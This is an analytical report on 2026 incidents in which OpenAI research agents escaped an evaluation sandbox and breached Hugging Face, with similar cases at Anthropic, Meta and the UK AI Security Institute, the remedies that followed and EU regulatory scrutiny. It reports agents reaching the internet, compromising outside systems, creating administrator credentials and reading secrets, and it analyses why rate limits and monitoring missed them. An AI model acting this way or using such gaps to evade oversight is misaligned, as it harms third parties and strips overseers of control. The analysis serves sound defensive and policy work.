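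All these alerts came at weekends. 27 June, 4 July and 11 July were Saturdays, and the 19 July alert arrived just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Neither company blames staffing. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

### What the first shutdown missed

Some of what the agents left behind was still usable after their runs ended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test on 19 July in which a different internal model found key material from earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage.

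OpenAI also did not find every copy of the models at once. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives, but it found the last copy four days later. That copy was a checkpoint that handled little traffic, so a search for busy workloads could easily have missed it. The broker's list of rented machines addresses this problem on a smaller scale.

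Much of this history relies on OpenAI's own account. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the independent research groups Redwood Research and METR to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the decision of 27 June and the response after 19 July.

### Why a rate limit might not have triggered

In the blog post *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 recovered actions over some 108 hours, or about one every 22 seconds. The overnight agent repairing tests makes a tool call every 20 seconds, so the recovered actions in the attack were on average slightly less frequent than that single agent's calls.

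A limit of 30 actions a minute allows 1,800 an hour, eleven times the attack's average. Even on 11 July, the busiest day, Hugging Face recovered only 7,677 actions, or about 320 an hour. The real totals were probably higher, because investigators could count only the actions they could reconstruct. Even if they recovered only one action in five, the average would still have been under half the limit.

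The actions were also spread across many runs. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack and took 17,600 actions, an average of about 25 each, or one every four hours or so. Some agents surely did far more than others, but a token bucket for each agent, with a burst of 20, would probably still have allowed most of the actions.

A single bucket shared by the whole group avoids that problem, but its limit has to be high enough for legitimate work. If 700 agents each worked at the overnight agent's pace, they would make 126,000 tool calls an hour. The attack would account for about one call in 770, far too few to stand out in the total.

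A limit on outside contacts would have worked better if it had covered the mirror's traffic as well as each container's. Counting only at the containers would have missed contacts that the mirror made for them, much as a control group misses work that the kernel charges elsewhere. These runs had no reason to contact Hugging Face's production systems, so the limit for those systems should have been zero, and the first attempt could have raised an alarm.

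Traffic volume was a more useful signal in the first episode. Agents sent the mirror so much traffic that it failed on 4 July, a week after staff had let the run continue. The overload interrupted the agents before anyone had decided to stop them. A cap on each run's use of the mirror might have exposed the activity sooner.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI lists most of its remedies under the heading "Changes made", although some were still unfinished when it published the report:

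| Measure | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| High-risk model code runs only inside virtual machines | In force |
| Two independent layers of network isolation, one at the sandbox and one at the cluster | In force for high-risk workloads |
| Staff who receive a page must pause the activity unless they can rule out a real problem within 30 minutes | In force |
| Monitors check models' written reasoning and their actions | In force for some work, with the aim of covering every model connected to tools |
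| Tools to halt runs by workload, agent or evaluation type | In development |
| Automatic termination when nobody answers a page | In development |
| A framework that defines which behaviour requires escalation, and rules on who may stop a run | In development |

OpenAI also removed the package service from this research environment. The two network layers address the weakness that the mirror exposed. If agents take over a service inside the sandbox's boundary, the cluster's own rules should still block its traffic. The layers need to be administered separately and run different software, since a stolen administrator credential or a single flaw could otherwise open both.

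The 30-minute rule requires staff to pause the runs unless they can show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. The June alert was not a false positive, so staff would have had to pause the runs. If the rule had applied to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, staff would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

OpenAI also aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. If notification and decision both take the full time, an hour passes before the pause, and agents could take about 320 actions in that hour at the attack's busiest daily average. That is far fewer than 17,600, but an hour may still be too long when an agent needs only one request to delete a database.

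The rule works only if somebody answers the page. Automatic termination would cover cases where nobody does. It will need a short deadline to be useful, and OpenAI has promised only "a short period of time". The tools for halting runs by type should shorten the shutdown. In this incident, it took until the next day to block every new launch. The tools would also have made the leftover copy easier to find, if they included every checkpoint.

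OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company has published a test of this estimate, and developers who build a monitor after an incident already know what it should look for. Even if the estimate is right, the page might not have prevented the breach, which happened two weeks after the alert of 27 June.

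The company makes similar claims for the safeguards in its commercial products. In preliminary tests, the instructions and software around its Codex agent cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than one percent of the original level. The evaluation ran without these safeguards, so it relied on containment alone.

### Other disclosures in 2026

Several organisations reported similar incidents within weeks. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the cases by reviewing more than 141,000 evaluation runs after OpenAI's announcement, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security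 During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, attributes the cases to misconfigured test environments and dates them to between April and July, which would mean the first went unnoticed for about three months.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error at Meta gave a model internet access, and that the model then broke into another company's systems. OpenAI also disclosed that its models had reached the internet from an evaluation that the security company Irregular ran and had meant to isolate.

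The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access to make its tests realistic. Its security team detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute found 19 instances of unsanctioned action across 122 attempts at two challenges, beginning on 25 July, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes. The agents' attempts against real people and organisations failed, and AISI knows of no harm from them. AISI started investigating within an hour of noticing the activity, Cyber Daily's *Oh no, not again* (2026) reports. Detection therefore took up to three days, but the response began much sooner than OpenAI's had in June.

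Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". This fits Anthropic's cases, which came to light only in a later review. It fits OpenAI's less well, because monitoring there produced an alert on 27 June and staff investigated it. However, OpenAI had no rule requiring a shutdown in response to the alert.

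### The European Commission's inquiry

In October 2026, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, as Euronews first reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

The Commission had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that proceedings against both companies could begin that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. The EU AI Act allows the Commission to fine a company up to 3 percent of its yearly sales. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging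 Face.

The Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the escapes could count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already disputing in October whether the Act covers internal research.

Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal law against hacking. He compared the incident to the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped.
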